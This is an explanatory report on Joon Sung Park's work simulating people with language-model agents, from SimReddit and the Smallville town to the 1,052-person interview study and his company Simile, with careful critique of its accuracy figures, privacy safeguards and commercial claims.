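# Joon Sung Park's case for simulating people and societies with AI

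## Simulated online communities and a simulated town, 2020–2023

Joon Sung Park is a computer scientist who uses AI to simulate people. He started a doctorate at Stanford University in 2020 and now heads Simile, a company that sells such simulations. He argues that AI can imitate individuals, and eventually whole societies, closely enough to let people test a policy, a social platform or a scientific theory on simulated people before trying it on real ones.

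In *Simulation*, an August 2026 podcast interview with Latent Space, Park says he trained as an artist and expected to make a living from art, but turned to computing in college because he had come to see it as the best medium available. Before his doctoral work at Stanford, he earned degrees from Swarthmore College and the University of Illinois, according to his RAISE Summit speaker biography, *Joon Sung Park*. His doctoral advisers, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, later founded Simile with him.

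Park's simulations use language models, AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer whatever text they receive (the prompt). The first ones ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Many of his colleagues were impressed that GPT-3 could sort and write text without specific training, but Park was more interested in what the training text contained. Much of it came from the web and social media, so it recorded how people talk, argue and respond to each other. Given a description of a person and a situation, the model could produce a plausible reaction. Park later used the term "generative agent" for a simulated person made by giving a model a description or record of someone and an instruction to act as that person.

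Social scientists had simulated societies long before this with agent-based models, in which each simulated person follows a few hand-written rules and the researcher watches what the group does. The economist Thomas Schelling (1971) gave the standard example in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*. Members of two groups occupy squares on a grid, and each moves to a vacant square if the share of neighbours from its own group falls below a threshold. With a threshold of one third, a member with eight neighbours moves if only two of them belong to its group and stays if three do. Even mild preferences can sort the grid into separate blocks. The model shows that individual choices can produce segregation, but not that they did so in any real city, and Schelling also listed other causes, including the practices of organisations.

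Park admires this model but thinks it is too simple. Schelling "had to reduce a lot of the complexity of human behavior", he said in *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He told Latent Space that red and blue dots are not a rich description of people, and that generative agents could make such models detailed enough to help with complex decisions. Both interviews credit Schelling's Nobel Prize to this early simulation work, but the award page, *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel 2005*, cites his game-theory analysis of conflict and cooperation. Anyone can work out why a dot moved by reading Schelling's rule. Park's approach gives up that advantage, because nobody can read a language model to find out why a simulated person did what it did.

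### Social Simulacra

Park first applied simulation to a practical problem in designing online platforms. A designer can test whether a button works with a handful of users, but cannot foresee how thousands of people will treat each other. In Sequoia Capital's June 2026 podcast interview *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park says that the only way to find out has been to release the design and see what happens, which does real harm if, say, a social media feed turns out to spread negative emotions.

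In *Social Simulacra* (2022), Park, Morris and colleagues describe the limits of the usual ways to test an online community. A small group of testers who know each other may never produce the trolling that a large community attracts. Only big platforms can compare two versions of a feature on live users. They do so mostly for small changes, and the users may not know they are part of an experiment. Their tool, SimReddit, fills a planned subreddit (a discussion community on the site Reddit) with simulated members before any real ones join.

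The designer enters a goal for the community, its rules, and about ten sample members, each with a name and a short description such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 then generates a thousand more members on similar themes. For each post, the program gives the model one member's description together with the community's goal and rules, and asks for a post by that person. The program adds replies one at a time. A weighted coin flip decides whether the thread continues, up to about eight replies, and about half the time the next reply comes from someone new to the conversation.

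Rules influence simulated members but do not guarantee obedience, since real members sometimes break rules too. In one run, a member described as "a bully and a troll" called impressionist painters "a bunch of melancholic idiots". After the designer added the rule "be kind", the same member wrote that he did not like them much but could see why others might. The designer can also choose a comment and ask how the thread would have gone if a troll or a moderator had replied to it, or rerun the whole community with nothing changed. Because text generation is partly random, each run comes out differently. Park and colleagues wanted designers to see this range of outcomes so that they would not treat any single run as a forecast.

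The first evaluation tested whether people could tell simulated threads from real ones. The team chose 50 subreddits that had started on or after GPT-3's release date, so that the model could not simply repeat them, and simulated each from its stated goal and rules. The 200 participants, in four groups of 50, browsed each real subreddit, then saw pairs of threads, one real and one synthetic, and picked the one they thought was real. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Participants who saw SimReddit's threads were wrong 41% of the time. Another group, which saw threads written by paid online workers imitating the same communities, was wrong 32% of the time. The error rate fell to 21% when the team withheld the community's goal and rules from the model, and to about a third when it withheld the member descriptions.

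The simulated threads were therefore hard to spot, but the human comparison was modest, since the online workers spent around ten minutes each on the task. Judging pairs of threads also does not show whether the simulated community as a whole had the same mix of topics or amount of abuse as the real one, which a designer would want to know.

The second evaluation was a study of 16 people with experience of designing or moderating online spaces. Each drafted a new subreddit, read what SimReddit generated from it, then revised the draft and read the new output. Thirteen had found it daunting to imagine how a new community might succeed or fail, and one recalled that "all the rules are set in reaction to the dumpster fire". All 16 reported something they had not expected. A designer planning a list of events in Pittsburgh liked seeing simulated members look for company to go sightseeing. Another,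 planning a forum on international affairs, read a post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realised that troll farms could get around a rule against misinformation. A third tested a moderator's warning on a simulated troll and got an apology, contempt and defiance in separate runs. This designer would have let the troll stay for the moment after the apology, but banned it permanently for the contempt and temporarily for the defiance.

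Fifteen of the 16 designers changed their designs, and ten were largely pleased with the new results. Fifteen also noticed things that real people would be unlikely to write. The study had no comparison group, such as designers working from a checklist of common problems, and it ended before any of the communities opened. It is good evidence that the tool made designers think of new problems, but whether their revised rules would have worked better on real members is unknown.

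One of the paper's headings reads "Social simulacra will not predict the future", and Park and colleagues apply this to any future model, however powerful. They also warn that a designer who sees no problem in the simulation may wrongly conclude that there is none. And since women and minorities often fall silent in hostile online spaces, a model that has learned from those spaces may leave them out too.

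### Smallville

Each member of SimReddit was defined only by a line of description, and nothing carried over from one thread to another. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) gave their simulated people a memory and put 25 of them in Smallville, a small town drawn like a video game. Each agent began with a paragraph about their job, character and relationships. Park and colleagues use words such as "decide" and "remember" for what the agents do, as this section does, but note that these are shorthand and imply no genuine agency.

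The program keeps a list, in plain English, of everything an agent does and notices. That list soon grows too long for a prompt, so the program scores each entry on how recently the agent used it, how important it is (the language model rates this from 1 to 10) and how closely it relates to the present situation. It scales the three scores to the same range, adds them up and gives the model the entries with the highest totals. When enough important things have happened, which is two or three times a day, the model also writes "reflections", which are general conclusions from recent memories, such as that a student is devoted to his research. The program adds these to the list, and later reflections can draw on them. The model also plans each agent's day, first in five to eight parts, then by the hour, then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, one agent ate lunch at 12:00, again at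 12:30 and again at 1:00. At each step the model checks whether the agent should change its plan because of something it has just seen.

The best-known result is a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave Isabella, who runs the café, the intention to hold one, and gave another agent, Maria, a crush on a student named Klaus. They left open how the news would spread and who would come. Over two simulated days, Isabella invited people and decorated the café with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Twelve agents heard about the party and five attended. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. When Park retold the story to Sequoia Capital, he described Isabella as thinking of the party herself, which overstates what emerged unprompted.

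News of an agent's run for mayor spread from one agent to eight. The share of agent pairs who knew of each other rose from 17% to 74%. The team checked the agents' claims against their stored memories and found that 6 of 453 answers about knowing other agents were false.

For a more controlled test, the researchers interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises and their views of others. They put the same questions to versions of the agents with parts of the system switched off, and to online workers who had watched a replay of an agent's life and answered in character. One hundred evaluators then ranked the answers by how believable they were. The team converted these rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a method for ranking players in online games. A higher rating meant that evaluators tended to rank those answers above the others.

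| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Online workers in character | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two rows. The order of the rows supports the claim that each part of the system helps. It is weaker evidence that the agents outperformed humans, because the workers were amateurs playing invented characters, and Park and colleagues say they did not intend this group to represent the best a person could do. They also report a gap of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom rows. That figure is based on the uncertainty in each TrueSkill rating, which shrinks as more rankings are added, so it is not comparable with effect sizes from ordinary experiments.

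Agents sometimes failed to retrieve a memory or retrieved only part of it. One was sure that he had to discuss the election at Isabella's party but unsure whether there was a party. Agents also embellished what they knew. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, because the model knew of the eighteenth-century economist. Some agents misused places, walking into an occupied one-person bathroom, entering shops after closing time, or regularly having lunch in the bar.

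The agents' excessive politeness is the error that matters most for simulating a society. Spouses spoke to each other formally, and Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event that did not fit her character. Over time, she took on other agents' interests. The paper's likely explanation is instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. The early GPT-3 behind SimReddit lacked this training. It readily produced trolls, but Park told Sequoia Capital that the lack of instruction tuning made it hard to control. The newer model behind Smallville could handle memories and plans, but its agents rarely refused one another.

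### Believable and accurate

Both projects tested whether simulated behaviour was believable to observers, but not whether it was accurate, meaning that it matched what a particular person or group actually did. Smallville could not have been accurate in this sense because its residents were fictional.

Park told Stanford HAI in 2023, "If you create believable individual agents, collectively they should also behave like humans." Smallville is a reason to doubt this. An agent who is slightly too agreeable can pass as a nice person, but if all 25 are too agreeable, the town has too little conflict, and a policy or platform that depends on how people handle conflict would look better there than it should. A later Stanford HAI article describes the team's next step as a move "From Believability to Accuracy". That step led to a study that compared simulations with 1,052 real people.

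### The 2023 paper's warnings

Park and colleagues list several limits of their work. Simulating 25 agents for two days cost thousands of dollars and took several days of computing, and two days is too short to show how the agents would behave over longer periods. Someone might persuade an agent that it remembers an event that never happened. The agents also inherit the language model's biases, and may be least believable as members of marginalised groups because the model has less data about them.

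The ethics section warns that users may become attached to the agents. It recommends that agents disclose that they are computer programs and that developers keep them from, for example, returning a confession of love. An application that misjudges its user could also annoy or harm that person. Because people could use agents for misinformation or tailored persuasion, the paper recommends that platforms log inputs and outputs.

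The fourth risk, over-reliance, bears directly on Park's later work. The paper argues that generative agents should "never be a substitute for real human input" in research or design. It recommends them for early design, when participants may be hard to gather, and for testing theories that would be difficult or risky to test on real people. Early design is the easier case because real users can correct the simulation later. But if a test is too dangerous to run on people, there may be no human result to check the simulation against.

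## Simulating 1,052 real people, 2024–2025

Park had practical uses in mind that required more than fictional characters like those in Smallville. "If you're designing a new policy, you want your simulations to be accurate," he said in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025). For his next project he simulated real people, who could answer the same questions as their agents.

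He also wanted to avoid stereotypes. Researchers who used language models to stand in for survey respondents often gave the model only a few traits, such as age, gender, race and political leaning. Every white, conservative, 50-year-old man who strongly supports the Republican Party then gets the same description, and the model has to rely on what it has learned about the type. Park said that models given a long interview "don't resort to making race-based generalizations as often".

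Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults and built a generative agent from each interview. The study first appeared in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and was later retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*.

### Interviews and tests

The recruitment firm Bovitz found the participants through an online panel, with quotas for traits such as age, race, education and party. They took part twice, two weeks apart, for $60 the first time and $30 the second. Bovitz counted 1,458 people as finishing the first round, and 1,052 of them also finished the second. This group matched the US population closely on race but less well on education and politics. In the group, 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and 35.3% were Democrats, against a target of 27.0%.

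The first round began with a two-hour spoken interview. Human interviewers would have struggled to hold more than a thousand long conversations consistently, so the team built an AI interviewer and told participants it was an AI. The program read each question aloud from a script and transcribed the answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on, within a time limit for each question. It might ask about favourite trails if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, but it went to the next question if someone gave their profession as dentist. To keep the prompt short, the program gave GPT-4o only the latest part of the transcript and running notes on what the participant had said earlier. The average participant got about 82 follow-up questions and spoke about 6,500 words.

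The script was a slightly shortened version of one from the American Voices Project, in which researchers interview a representative sample of Americans about their lives. It opens by asking for the participant's life story and later turns to social and political questions, such as how they have been thinking about race. Park and colleagues chose a script by outside researchers so that they could not tailor the interview to their own tests. They later found that the interview still nearly duplicated 27 of the study's 177 multiple-choice survey questions, and stopped counting those questions.

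To get an answer from an agent, the program puts the entire transcript into the prompt and instructs the model to respond as that person. This is simpler than in Smallville, where the program had to select relevant memories. The program also gives the agent comments on the transcript, which the model wrote beforehand from the viewpoint of various experts. For example, an economist might describe someone as cautious, and a social psychologist might note how outgoing they are.

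Participants and agents took the same four tests:

- the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes, behaviour and background
- the Big Five inventory, a questionnaire with 44 items that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism
- five decisions from economic games with real money at stake, such as how much of a sum to give to another player or pay into a shared pot
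- five published social science experiments, on subjects such as how perceived intent affects blame

Two weeks later, the human participants repeated all four.

### The 85% figure

People do not always answer a survey the same way twice. On the GSS, participants gave the same answer after two weeks 81.25% of the time. The interview simulations, meaning the agents with access to the transcripts, matched 68.85% of participants' original answers. Park and colleagues divided the agents' accuracy by this retest agreement to get a normalized accuracy:

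68.85% ÷ 81.25% = 0.85

A score of 1 means that an agent matched a person's answers as well as the person did when answering again two weeks later. The demographic simulations had a raw accuracy of 57.9%, which gives a score of 0.71.

Press coverage and Park's own talks tend to shorten this result to "85%", which is easy to misread because it is a normalized accuracy. The agents matched about 69% of participants' answers. Random guessing would match about 35%, for a normalized accuracy of 0.43. Adding demographic traits raises that score to 0.71, and adding the interview raises it to 0.85.

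When the team reanalysed the study in 2026, it found that the published demographic score came from the wrong prompt, which contained about 18 background answers but no age, party or ideology. The prompt described in the paper scored 56.2%, so the advantage of interviews was slightly larger than published.

The team also tried agents based on a short paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger. On the GSS, these did no better than the demographic simulations. Long interviews evidently include information that the short descriptions leave out, but an interview much shorter than two hours may be enough. In a test with 100 agents, deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered normalized accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.79. Bullet-point summaries worked about as well as full transcripts, which suggests the model relied more on the facts people gave than on how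 they phrased them.

Accuracy varied widely by question. The agents matched 97% of answers about marital status, which people are likely to mention when they tell their life story, but only 33% of answers about government spending on space exploration. The average therefore combines facts participants had told the interviewer with opinions the model had to infer, so accuracy on opinions alone is probably lower than the headline figure.

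In the 2026 reanalysis, survey answers worked about as well as interviews, although interviews had also seemed to be the better source in 2024. In the 2024 results, agents that received a person's survey and experiment answers instead of an interview had a normalized accuracy of 0.76, below even the agents with most of the interview missing.

### Personality, games and experiments

For the Big Five personality traits, the team correlated each person's five scores with their agent's, and again divided by the correlation between the person's own two attempts. The agents based on interviews scored 0.80, higher than those based on demographics or self-descriptions.

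The same calculation gave 0.66 for the economic games, but the interviews did not help here, since the three kinds of agent showed no significant difference in error. The 0.66 also makes the agents look better than they were, because the correlation is calculated across each person's five decisions. An agent can score well just by knowing how people generally behave in each game. When Park and colleagues later compared participants with each other within each game, the correlation for the same agents averaged only 0.09, meaning the agents could barely tell generous participants from selfish ones.

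The five experiments tested whether a group of agents reacts to a change in circumstances as a group of people does. Four of the five published effects appeared among the team's own participants, and the agents reproduced the same four. The exception was a study of whether people are more willing to harm a stranger for their own benefit when a description dehumanises the stranger. The absence of this effect in both groups counts in the agents' favour, because a model that merely repeated published findings would probably have reproduced it.

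The agents usually got the direction of an effect right but greatly exaggerated its size. In an experiment on feelings about fairness, the effect was 0.40 standard deviations among participants and 1.34 among the interview-based agents. In another, on the benefits of stepping into a conflict between friends, it was 0.93 among participants and 2.98 among the agents. Someone who used the agents to pilot a public health message might correctly conclude that it works but expect about three times its real effect.

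The 2024 paper gave a more favourable impression by reporting a correlation of 0.98 between human and simulated effect sizes. A correlation does not change if agents exaggerate every effect by the same factor, and five experiments are too few to estimate it with any precision. The 0.98 figure also depended on a calculation error in one of the experiments, and fell to 0.68 after the team corrected it.

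Interviews made the agents' accuracy more even across groups. The team measured the gap in accuracy between the groups that the agents predicted best and worst. In a revised version of the paper, the gap between political groups on the GSS was 13.75 percentage points for demographic simulations and 8.60 for interview simulations. The gap between racial groups fell from 3.39 to 2.22. The agents still predicted strong liberals and strong Democrats more accurately than conservatives and Republicans, so a simulation of how the country would react to a policy would be less reliable for people on the right.

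### "What if" questions

*Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a May 2025 policy brief for Stanford HAI by Park, Zou and colleagues, describes the agents as a way to ask "what if" questions, such as how people would react to a new public health message, a product launch, or a major economic or political shock. If the agents are accurate, researchers could use them to try out many interventions and theories. The 2024 study gives further examples, including whether a change to social media would reduce political polarisation and how a new government policy might affect economic behaviour.

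Park had put the case more strongly in January, when he told Stanford HAI that he expected such agents to drive much of future policymaking and science. He said simulation might finally help solve problems such as climate change and pandemics. He called the agents' success with four of the five experiments "a great sign that we can already support these concrete use cases".

In the brief, Park and colleagues are more cautious about what the agents can do now, writing that they "could become useful tools" for estimating attitudes and the effects of experiments within surveys. For instance, someone planning a national survey could use them to estimate the average answer to each question in advance. This modest use fits the 2023 paper's advice to simulate early in a project and involve real people later.

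Even so, the 85% figure measures accuracy for individuals, so it does not show how well the agents would predict a group's overall result. Suppose that 30 of 100 agents give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. If 15 wrongly say yes and 15 wrongly say no, the errors cancel and the overall result is exactly right. If all 30 wrongly say yes, the share of yes answers is 30 percentage points too high.

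Park and colleagues leave two questions open: how accurately the agents predict behaviour, as opposed to attitudes, and what it would take to estimate the effects of a policy change. The 2024 results already gave some reason to doubt the agents' accuracy about behaviour. The economic games were the only one of the four tests in which people's choices affected how much money they received, and the only one in which interviews did not help. Policy effects are even harder to estimate, because polarisation and pandemics depend on people influencing each other over months or years, and the study tested each agent by itself.

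Because of these gaps, the brief advises policymakers to use agents only for the kinds of application researchers have validated, and to "critically examine analyses that overclaim what generative agents can actually achieve today". Park and colleagues also call for ways for users to judge when they can trust a simulation, since an inaccurate one can look just as convincing as an accurate one. Their own claim that the agents are "remarkably effective in simulating individuals' real-world personalities" deserves the same scrutiny, because they support it first with the GSS result, which concerns people's attitudes and backgrounds more than their personalities.

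### Consent and control of the agents

Simulating real people created privacy risks that Smallville did not have. Participants had spoken for two hours about their families, experiences and political views, and a leak could do them considerable harm. The team replaced names with pseudonyms, but a detailed life story can still identify the person who told it. Someone could also manipulate an agent into making defamatory statements, then attribute those statements to the real person.

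The researchers spent more than six months on the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board. They told participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more from the interviews than the models of 2024 could. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the team has promised that for 25 years it will do its best to honour requests to remove data.

The team decided not to release the agents to the public and planned two levels of access for researchers. Academics who signed a usage agreement could get combined results for groups of agents, but only on fixed tasks such as the surveys and experiments in the study. To ask individual agents their own questions, researchers would have to explain their purpose and any potential harm to participants, then wait for approval. The stricter rule was necessary because a researcher with unlimited questions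 might work out who a participant was without seeing the transcript. It also made permission hardest to get for the most ambitious use of the agents, simulating how people interact, because that requires individual responses.

By November 2026 the team had publicly released neither the interviews nor the agents built from them. Park and colleagues state that participants consented only to academic research, so Park's company, Simile, cannot use the data commercially.

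Park thinks people should control their agents as well as be protected from misuse. He told Stanford HAI that an agent is a kind of self-portrait and, like genomic data, should belong to the person it represents. An audit log would let participants see what their agents were doing, and anyone who objected could have their agent removed "from all contexts where it is functioning". It is unclear how much of this existed in 2025. Stanford HAI's January article describes the log as established, but in the May brief Park and colleagues write only that they had "proposed the possibility" of one.

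The comparison with genomic data also points to a problem with individual control. Like a genome, a life story contains information about a person's relatives, but only the person interviewed consented to its use. If that person later withdraws, this cannot undo what researchers have already learned from the agent.

Park and colleagues want some of these protections to become policy. They suggest that funders make monitoring and consent conditions of research grants, and that policymakers explore rules giving people rights to access and delete their data. They also recommend considering firm limits on which simulations of people to allow, and raise the case of an agent that simulates someone who has died.

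## Simulation as a guide for companies and governments, 2026

Park founded Simile with his former advisers, Bernstein and Liang, and with Lainie Yallen, who leads the business side. The company uses data about real people to build simulated populations, and sells access to the simulations. The pharmacy chain CVS Health is a customer, and the polling firm Gallup provides survey participants and is testing the method.

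In the 2025 policy brief, Park suggested using agents to estimate survey answers in advance. As head of Simile, he now argues that simulation could inform almost any decision that affects people, and could eventually answer questions about whole societies that surveys and experiments cannot.

### Real people first, then their agents

Simile still begins by questioning real people. A client names a population, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile recruits and pays members of that group, then interviews and surveys them in a session that might last 15 minutes. It builds agents from the data, and the client can ask the agents as many further questions as it likes.

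Park's case starts from a practical limit of surveys. He told Latent Space that he would never answer 1,000 questions for one company, even if he wanted to help. Organisations rarely consult their users, though they like to say they have, because it is slow and expensive and people are busy. According to his Sequoia Capital interview, clients now test five to ten ideas at most, and agents would let them try 1,000 ideas on 1,000 subgroups. Simile can also reuse an agent in later studies. Park accepts that some facts about a person go out of date, such as how often they visited CVS last week, but he expects traits like risk tolerance to stay much the same.

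All this depends on agents remaining accurate on questions further from what the real people talked about. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe how Gallup is testing this. Since autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of its randomly sampled panel have given in-depth interviews. For the general population, the agents' answers were close enough to real ones to justify continuing, particularly on topics near those of the interviews, though Marlar and Ritter give no figures. Gallup is still measuring how quickly accuracy falls as questions move further from the interviews, and how quickly agents become outdated.

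Gallup's plans are narrower than Park's. It will not use simulated answers in its published population estimates or in place of people in its tracking research. It sees more promise in using agents to refine a questionnaire or explore a new idea before a full study.

### What people say and what they do

Even an accurate survey can mislead a company, because people do not always act as they say they will. Park calls this the say–do gap. He expects language models to reproduce attitudes better than behaviour because they learned mostly from what people wrote online.

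Simile tries to close the gap with three kinds of data: interviews, records of behaviour such as purchases, and randomized controlled trials. In these trials, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a situation, so they can attribute a difference in average results to the version. Park values trials most because they show what causes people to change their behaviour. He counts a choice as behaviour only if something real is at stake, as when an experimental online shop delivers the items that participants choose to buy.

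Park also told Sequoia Capital that life stories help a model translate between attitudes and behaviour. The economic games in his 2024 study give little support for this, because interviews did not help there.

The best public evidence for training on trials comes from *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, a 2025 Stanford paper by Kolluri, Wu, Park and colleagues. The team collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They then fine-tuned existing language models, training them further on data from 170 of the experiments, and tested them on the other 40. Each training example gave a participant's demographic traits, what the participant had read, and a question, and the model learned to predict the answer.

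They measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the distribution of the real ones. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 is the full length of the scale.

| Source of the predicted answers | Average distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
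| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five sample answers | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| Real answers, resampled | 0.125 |

Chance variation alone produces the distance in the last row, and fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the error above that level. Before fine-tuning, a fairly small open model did no better than an even spread of answers. Afterwards it did better than GPT-4o, though only slightly when GPT-4o had seen a few sample answers. The fine-tuned model did better still when it had trained on other versions of the same experiment, which would suit a researcher who has tested several messages and wants to predict the effect of one more.

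Predictions for individuals got slightly worse. The same model's score fell from 72.9% to 69.5% on a measure of how close each predicted answer came to the real one, where random guessing scores 61%. Kolluri and colleagues explain that always predicting the average answer keeps individual errors small but gives a distribution with no spread. A model that reproduces the spread will make larger individual errors. The paper's main gains were in distributions, although Park, apparently referring to it, told Latent Space that its results were geared towards individuals.

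Two things limit how far the result supports Simile's plan. The distance compares answers within each version of an experiment, but a trial is meant to find the difference between versions. If a model's answers are too high by a tenth of the scale in both versions, it gets the difference right. If they are a tenth too high in one and a tenth too low in the other, the distance is the same but the difference is wrong by a fifth of the scale. The experiments also mostly asked for opinions, such as how worried people were about the economy, which count as attitudes under Park's definition. The study therefore shows that training on trials improves predictions of survey answers, but it leaves the gap between what people say and what they do largely untested.

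### Rational models

Park believes the leading AI companies are building the wrong kind of model for his purpose. They train models to be rational and to excel at problems with objective answers, while people have tastes, biases and habits. When he lived a 40-minute walk from the Stanford campus, he often walked home because it helped him think, but he expects a model to suggest a bus or an Uber. He told Sequoia Capital that progress in simulating people with current methods had "sort of plateaued" even as models grew.

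Park told Latent Space that frontier models reach 50 to 60% for the general population and 20 to 30% for niche groups on the topics clients care about, and that Simile aims for 85%. He did not describe the test. Random guessing scored 43% on the survey behind the original 85% figure, so the 20 to 30% figures almost certainly come from different questions or a different measure. The original 85% came from giving interview transcripts to a general-purpose model, so it supports collecting better data about people but is little help in judging whether Simile needs its own model.

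Other evidence on the plateau is mixed. *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, found that the best models simulate people with "meaningful but modest" accuracy. Larger models did better, and accuracy closely tracked scores on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. This is the opposite of what Park describes, though a plateau could have begun with models released since. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model. Each larger version came closer to human choices in a game about outguessing an opponent. In a game about paying into a shared pot, the second-largest version matched people's average first contribution, but the largest contributed less than a third as much.

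Park also reports early signs that Simile's models improve predictably with more human data and computing power. He has not yet published the curve, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the progress of general-purpose models.

### Simulating a society

Park wants to simulate the indirect effects of a decision, as well as people's first reactions, once agents can interact. For example, a carmaker's new electric car might appeal to buyers but make the company's petrol cars look old-fashioned, so that total sales fall. A survey about the electric car alone would not show that drop.

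His larger examples are public problems. He wants to know when bank runs happen, how countries with competing interests could cooperate on climate change, and what signs show that a democracy is about to collapse. In five or ten years, he hopes to simulate all eight billion people on Earth. He imagines single runs that take months and cost $100 million, and thinks one would be worth it if it settled a fundamental question about society.

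In both interviews, these are plans for the future. Simile now mostly tests products and messages, but it also runs some simulations in which agents interact, such as rehearsals of earnings calls. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026), Park said the model had forecast eight of ten analysts' questions on one call. This is hard to judge without knowing how many an experienced finance team would have guessed. Simile's *The Simulation Company* goes further than Park, saying that the company has already "built the first AI simulation of society". It adds that clients use Simile to test policy changes and model the outcomes of lawsuits.

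Park is more hesitant about politics. He told Latent Space that Simile had not yet worked deeply in that area and wanted safeguards first. Simile's *Announcing our $100M Series A* says that simulators can help society or "be used to manipulate it". A campaign could use the same agents to find out what voters need or which misleading message would work best on them.

Park distinguishes simulation from prediction. A company may know from a forecast that its sales will fall in six months without knowing how to prevent it. He wants users to give the simulator a goal and get back steps for reaching it, some of which may be counterintuitive. When events could unfold in several ways, he wants to show the range of outcomes and how each could come about, so that people can prepare.

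A simulation therefore does not have to forecast one correct future. A government might benefit from seeing an unexpected way a bank run could start, even if the simulator cannot estimate how likely it is. But choosing between two policies requires an accurate prediction of the difference between their effects, which can be harder than predicting what happens if nothing changes. When a Latent Space host asked why anyone would need a simulation to learn that bad news hurts a politician, Park answered that the size of an effect is hard to judge even when its direction is obvious. In his 2024 study, though, agents exaggerated some effects about threefold.

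### A threshold for accuracy

For questions with a fixed set of answers, Park's standard is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated share of each answer. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Park told Sequoia Capital that a distance below 0.15 is "quite strong evidence for making decisions". Kolluri and colleagues use a different distance measure, so their 0.151 is not comparable.

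Suppose that 52% of people would vote for a proposal and 48% against, but the simulation gives 45% for and 55% against:

½ × (|0.52 − 0.45| + |0.48 − 0.55|) = 0.07

The simulation passes easily, but it predicts defeat for a proposal that would win. On any yes-or-no question, the distance equals the error in the percentage, so the threshold allows errors of almost 15 percentage points. The sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people is about three percentage points.

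An error of that size is sometimes harmless. If 80% of customers prefer a new design and the simulation estimates 68%, the company will make the same choice. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how close the decision is, and no single number suits every use. The measure also does not account for the order of answers, so moving a tenth of respondents from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts the same as moving them to "strongly disagree".

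Park compares the field to the early days of statistics, when scientists had to agree on what counted as strong evidence, and says Simile is working on such standards. He did not explain in the interview how 0.15 was derived.

### Outcomes that converge

The threshold applies to agents that answer separately. When agents interact, they react to one another's mistakes, and Sequoia's interviewer asked whether the errors build up. Park replied that it depends on the question. Some processes converge, tending towards the same result despite small errors. As a network of web pages grows, for instance, a few pages end up with most of the links. Other processes diverge, and small differences can lead to very different outcomes, as in an election or the events before the First World War.

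The same process can have both predictable and unpredictable outcomes. It may be possible to predict that a market will produce one dominant product but not which product it will be, and a company usually cares about which product. Park agrees that the two kinds of outcome can coexist. When asked for a mathematical account of when each occurs, he called it "a real research frontier". For now, a client has no general way of knowing in advance whether an error in the agents will fade or grow.

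A simulation can also converge on behavior that people don't show. Bin Tareaf ran 12 language models through five classic games, 9,115 runs in all, and compared them with published human results. In one game, four players each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds and decide how many to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. People typically start by contributing about half and end at about 15%. At the start, eight of 11 models passed a test for closeness to the human level, using a margin set in advance. None was close by the end, when seven contributed more than at the start, three the same amount, and only one less.

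In an older agent-based model whose players follow a simple rule of contributing if others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, reproducing the decline that ten of the 11 language models missed. Park presents generative agents as a richer replacement for such models, but here the extra detail did not make the group's behaviour more realistic.

The language models did better at a game in which 24 agents try to settle on a shared name. Ten of the 12 models usually formed a convention, as groups of people do. In the human experiments, a committed minority of 21 to 25% could overturn an established convention. Bin Tareaf could estimate this tipping point for seven models. Two tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more, so none fell within the human range. A simulation could therefore correctly show a norm forming but still mislead users about how many people it takes to change it.

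The models were small and openly available, and they had only brief character descriptions to work from. The people in the original experiments were mostly Western students. The results do not show how larger models or agents built from interviews would behave.

### Running a simulation many times

When a question can lead to different outcomes each time the simulation runs, Park proposes running it perhaps 100 times and reporting how often each outcome occurs. He would then resample those results to calculate how confident to be in the frequencies. This builds on SimReddit, which let designers rerun a simulated community.

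Repeated runs show how much the simulator's results vary, but they cannot reveal an error that every run shares. For example, if an election is a toss-up but the agents all favor the incumbent slightly more than real voters do, the incumbent might win 90 of 100 runs. Resampling those runs would give a range of about 84 to 96%. With 10,000 runs, the range would narrow to within a point of 90%, even though the incumbent's true chance of winning is 50%. Only a comparison with real people could expose the error.

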